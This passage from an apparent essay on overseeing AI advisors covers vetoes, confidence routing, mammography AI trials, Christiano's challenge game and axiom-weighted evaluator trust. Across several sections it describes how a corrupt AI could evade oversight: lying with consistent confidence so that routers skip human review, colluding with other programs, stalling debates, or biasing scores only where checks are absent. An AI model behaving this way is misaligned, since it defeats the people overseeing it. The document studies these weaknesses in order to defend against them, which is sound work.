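However, this veto disappears as the AI's record improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the odds are still 42 to 1 in its favor after a human objects, and the action goes ahead. A developer who wants protection against a corrupt AI with an excellent record therefore has to give the human a veto in advance and refuse to reconsider it when the odds favor the AI.

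If every AI advisor has a veto, a single corrupt AI can block any plan, including one to retrain it. Blocking an action also protects people only if doing nothing is safe. A veto therefore works much better for deciding whether to release a new model, which can wait, than for deciding whether to shut down a model that is already misbehaving.

### Why confident mistakes escape human review

Routing is meant to avoid needless objections by asking humans only about the answers that seem doubtful. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity*, it raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the humans also had the AI's search results and quotations. The researchers give two reasons for this. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and the humans' accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI was unsure. The researchers chose the 62%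 confidence cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, which probably overstates the gain a little, but a range of cut-offs below 74% also improved on the AI alone.

Even in this successful case, humans never saw most of the AI's mistakes. The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to humans. The other 125 were in sentences the system accepted without human review because the AI was confident about them.

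Later studies found smaller gains or none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the best of three routing rules raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. That is a gain of about four of the 952 test questions, although human majorities had corrected the AI on 85. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. Because the AI was usually the better judge, the rules left 93% to 99% of the questions to it.

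*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the Sampura study, tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of rescaling that measure, and a pairing of humans with a model. Even when the researchers used the routing policy that did best on the test questions for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source, whether the humans or the model. This is a strict standard, since a developer often wouldn't know in advance which source was better at a given task. But an ideal chooser would have gained more than ten points, so the routers captured very little of the possible gain.

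Part of the explanation is that confidence can be accurate on average and still not help with routing. Suppose an AI is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence on every one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it matches how often the AI is right, but it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. A score called AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In the Sampura study, the models' stated confidence scored 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement within the human committees scored 0.64. Rescaling the confidence figures improved their calibration, but didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

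On the three deception tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, every measure of the AI's confidence scored about 0.5, so none helped show whether to rely on the human or the AI. Such a signal matters most on these tasks, because they most resemble catching a corrupt AI and because humans and the AI made unusually different mistakes on two of them.

The Sampura researchers also tried replacing the AI's stated confidence with small programs trained to predict, from the internal activity of an open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, whether its answer was right. None of these methods consistently beat the better of the two sources. Another router was a language model that read each question and judged whether humans were likely to have an advantage. It found more of the human corrections than a router based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also replaced more correct AI answers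 with wrong human ones. On the deception tasks, the two routers missed many of the same corrections.

A dishonest AI makes routing by confidence even less useful. The fact-checking experiment measured confidence by how often 50 repeated answers agreed. This works for an honest AI, whose answers vary when it is unsure. But an AI that is lying about a sentence can give the same false answer all 50 times, and the router will then record complete confidence and not send the sentence to a human.

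Spot checks of the confident answers would show roughly how often they are wrong, but would probably miss a single lie that matters, just as spot checks of a simulated committee would. Humans therefore need to judge every case for the most dangerous decisions, and the developer needs a way to settle their disagreements with the AI advisors.

### Radiologists and AI in breast-cancer screening

Breast-cancer screening has dealt with this problem on a large scale. In traditional screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In many programmes they read it independently, and if either is suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Holding this meeting is much cheaper than recalling every woman whose mammogram worries only one reader.

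Early studies estimated what would happen if AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used records of 122,969 Norwegian examinations. With two radiologists, 8.8% of examinations went to consensus. With one radiologist and an AI set to flag 5.8% of examinations, the same share as the average radiologist, 10.4% would have gone to consensus. The share rises because the AI and the radiologist often flag different examinations. The figures imply that they would both have flagged only 1.2% of examinations, compared with roughly 2.8% for two radiologists. The estimated number of cancers found was slightly lower with the AI, at 5.9 per 1,000 examinations compared with 6.1.

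ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested the idea on new patients. An AI system from the South Korean company Lunit acted as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists, according to DOTmed, a medical-equipment news site. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the cases of nearly 5,500 of the 54,991 women went to consensus discussion, and the radiologists recalled 1,348 women. The table, from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, shows how the outcome depended on who had raised the concern.

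| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The consensus group was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a radiologist as one flagged by the AI, but the recalls that began with the AI were more than six times as likely to find cancer. For invasive cancers alone, the rates were 13% for recalls that began with the AI and about 3% for those that began with a radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The group may have recalled only the women with the most convincing AI flags, which would raise the share of cancers found, so these figures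 don't prove that the radiologists were prejudiced against the AI. When AuntMinnie reported the results, the researchers had not yet counted the cancers that later appeared in women whose flags the group had dismissed, so nobody could say how often those dismissals were wrong.

The table also shows the value of a different kind of advisor. Among recalled women, cancer was no more likely when two radiologists were suspicious and the AI was not than when one radiologist alone was suspicious. When the AI and one radiologist were both suspicious, the chance of cancer was 25%. The radiologists seem to have shared many of their false alarms, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared to be.

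A German programme recorded both kinds of disagreement in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 260,739 examinations in which radiologists used AI. When radiologists saw nothing suspicious but the AI did, the software could show a warning. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings shown, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to consensus although the AI had labelled them normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

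The human objections led to about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for the accepted AI warnings. A rule that maximised accuracy would discard those objections, sparing 1,885 women an unnecessary recall but missing 20 cancers. As in the veto calculation, whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

In these programmes, radiologists also settled disputes between radiologists and the AI, so one side of each dispute decided the outcome. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that partly remedied this. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, so the initial judgments were independent. The AI's highest-risk cases then went automatically to a meeting of both readers and a programme director, all of whom could see the AI's result. The director took part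 in the final decision without having made an initial judgment, but was also human.

The latest large trial, MASAI in Sweden, used AI differently. Lund University explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

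The main outcome was interval cancer, which appears after a screening has missed it and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 cases per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be chance, but the result rules out a large loss of safety. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, in which AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

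MASAI is strong evidence that humans and AI can work well together, and it avoids the main weakness of routing because at least one radiologist reads every image. (AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a scheme in which the AI decides alone whenever it is confident.) But MASAI doesn't show that the radiologists remained independent, since they could see the AI's marks. A faulty or hacked AI could also give a cancer a low score, which would remove the second radiologist from a case that needed one. These trials had two advantages that an agent's overseers often lack: nobody had reason to expect sabotage, and biopsies eventually showed who had been right about many of the disputed images.

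### Making advisors argue and pay for mistakes

Paul Christiano's proposal on Arbital for a crowd of mostly untrustworthy programs settles disagreements by the reasons behind an answer, which votes, vetoes and routing all ignore. Each program starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on extra computing power. Any program may propose an action and claim that the human in charge would approve of it, and any other may challenge the claim. The two then argue, and the human decides who is right. If the challenge succeeds, the human blocks the action and the proposer gives points to the challenger. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the human gives points to the proposer.

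The number of programs on each side makes no difference. One helpful program can stop an action that nine others support, as with a veto, but it loses points if its objections keep failing. This penalty discourages mistaken objections, which are a serious drawback of a veto. To save the human's time, the programs also bet on what the human would believe after hearing both sides, and the human looks only at claims on which the programs disagree substantially.

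Christiano guesses that the game works if and only if the arguments do. This condition is demanding because the programs bet on what the human will believe, which may not be true. Suppose a challenger correctly predicts that a plan is dangerous but also predicts that its explanation won't convince the human. It can expect to lose points by challenging the plan, so a program that acts to preserve its budget will stay silent. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, people were right 57.6% of the time after reading both sides. If the human arbiter were that accurate, a challenger who was right and staked ten points at even odds would gain only about 1.5 points on average, and a run of bad luck could easily use up its budget.

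Debaters can also exploit the procedure. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses a simple mathematical model and finds that debaters may have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing. In Christiano's game, an unresolved challenge lets the action proceed, so stalling helps the proposer. The human could instead block any action still in dispute when time runs out, but then a malicious program could block any action by prolonging the argument.

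The game also assumes that the crowd includes a program willing and able to expose a bad proposal. Christiano notes that collusion becomes a serious worry if the programs care only about points, because they could agree never to challenge one another and share the points. He thinks similar rules might work for people, so a human could join the game as a challenger and would have less reason to collude. But that human would have to notice the problem and out-argue a very capable AI.

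### Judging the judges by known facts

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to find the honest minority without relying on arguments. Their agent learns from several evaluators, each of whom scores its actions. Now and then it compares the scores with an axiom, a fact or safety rule that the designers are sure of. After each check, it updates its trust in every evaluator:

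new weight = old weight × exp(−η × |evaluator's score − axiom's score|)

where η sets how quickly trust changes. The agent then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and learns from the weighted average of the scores.

In one test, an agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid, where its real task was to reach a goal worth 20 points and avoid lava worth −50. Four fifths of the evaluators falsely gave 10 points for visiting a worthless "candy" square and scored lava at −1. Agents that learned from the average or median score learned to seek the candy. The agent with axioms was given lava's true score of −50, so it soon stopped trusting the evaluators who had scored it at −1 and learned the real task. In a simpler test, Ghasemi and Crowley also tried a standard method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from how well the evaluators agree. It worked well when 20% of them were biased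 but failed when 60% were.

The central assumption is that honest evaluators match the axioms better than biased ones do, by at least some margin γ. If so, the total weight of the biased evaluators after t checks is at most

(number biased / number honest) × exp(−η × γ × t)

Twelve checks reduce the biased group's influence to below 1% when there are eight biased evaluators and two honest ones, with η = 0.5 and a margin of 1. The method needs at least one honest evaluator. It failed when every evaluator was biased, as Ghasemi and Crowley predicted.

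The assumption is easy to satisfy in the grid because the dishonest evaluators lie about lava, which the agent can check. A cleverer group would score lava correctly and lie only about the candy. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an evaluator who adapts to the checks must either keep its bias small or lose its influence, but the proof assumes that the axiom gives an unbiased reading of the true reward. An axiom that covers only lava gives no information about candy. Designers must also write the axioms by hand, which Ghasemi and Crowley consider the main limitation of their method.

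A mixed pool has another problem, because the update lowers an advisor's weight for honest mistakes as well as lies. Suppose a human misjudges 30% of the checks, and a corrupt AI, which lies only where nobody can check, misjudges 1%. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and η is 0.5, after 100 checks the human has about half a millionth of the AI's weight. The method then amounts to weighing advisors by their past accuracy, and has the same result.

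The designers can reduce this danger by choosing checks that an honest person rarely fails and a corrupt AI has a reason to fail. One such check is to ask whether an agent's report matches the record of what it did, if the record is secure and easy to read. A difficult chemistry question is a poor check, because the human may not know the answer and the AI has nothing to gain by answering falsely.
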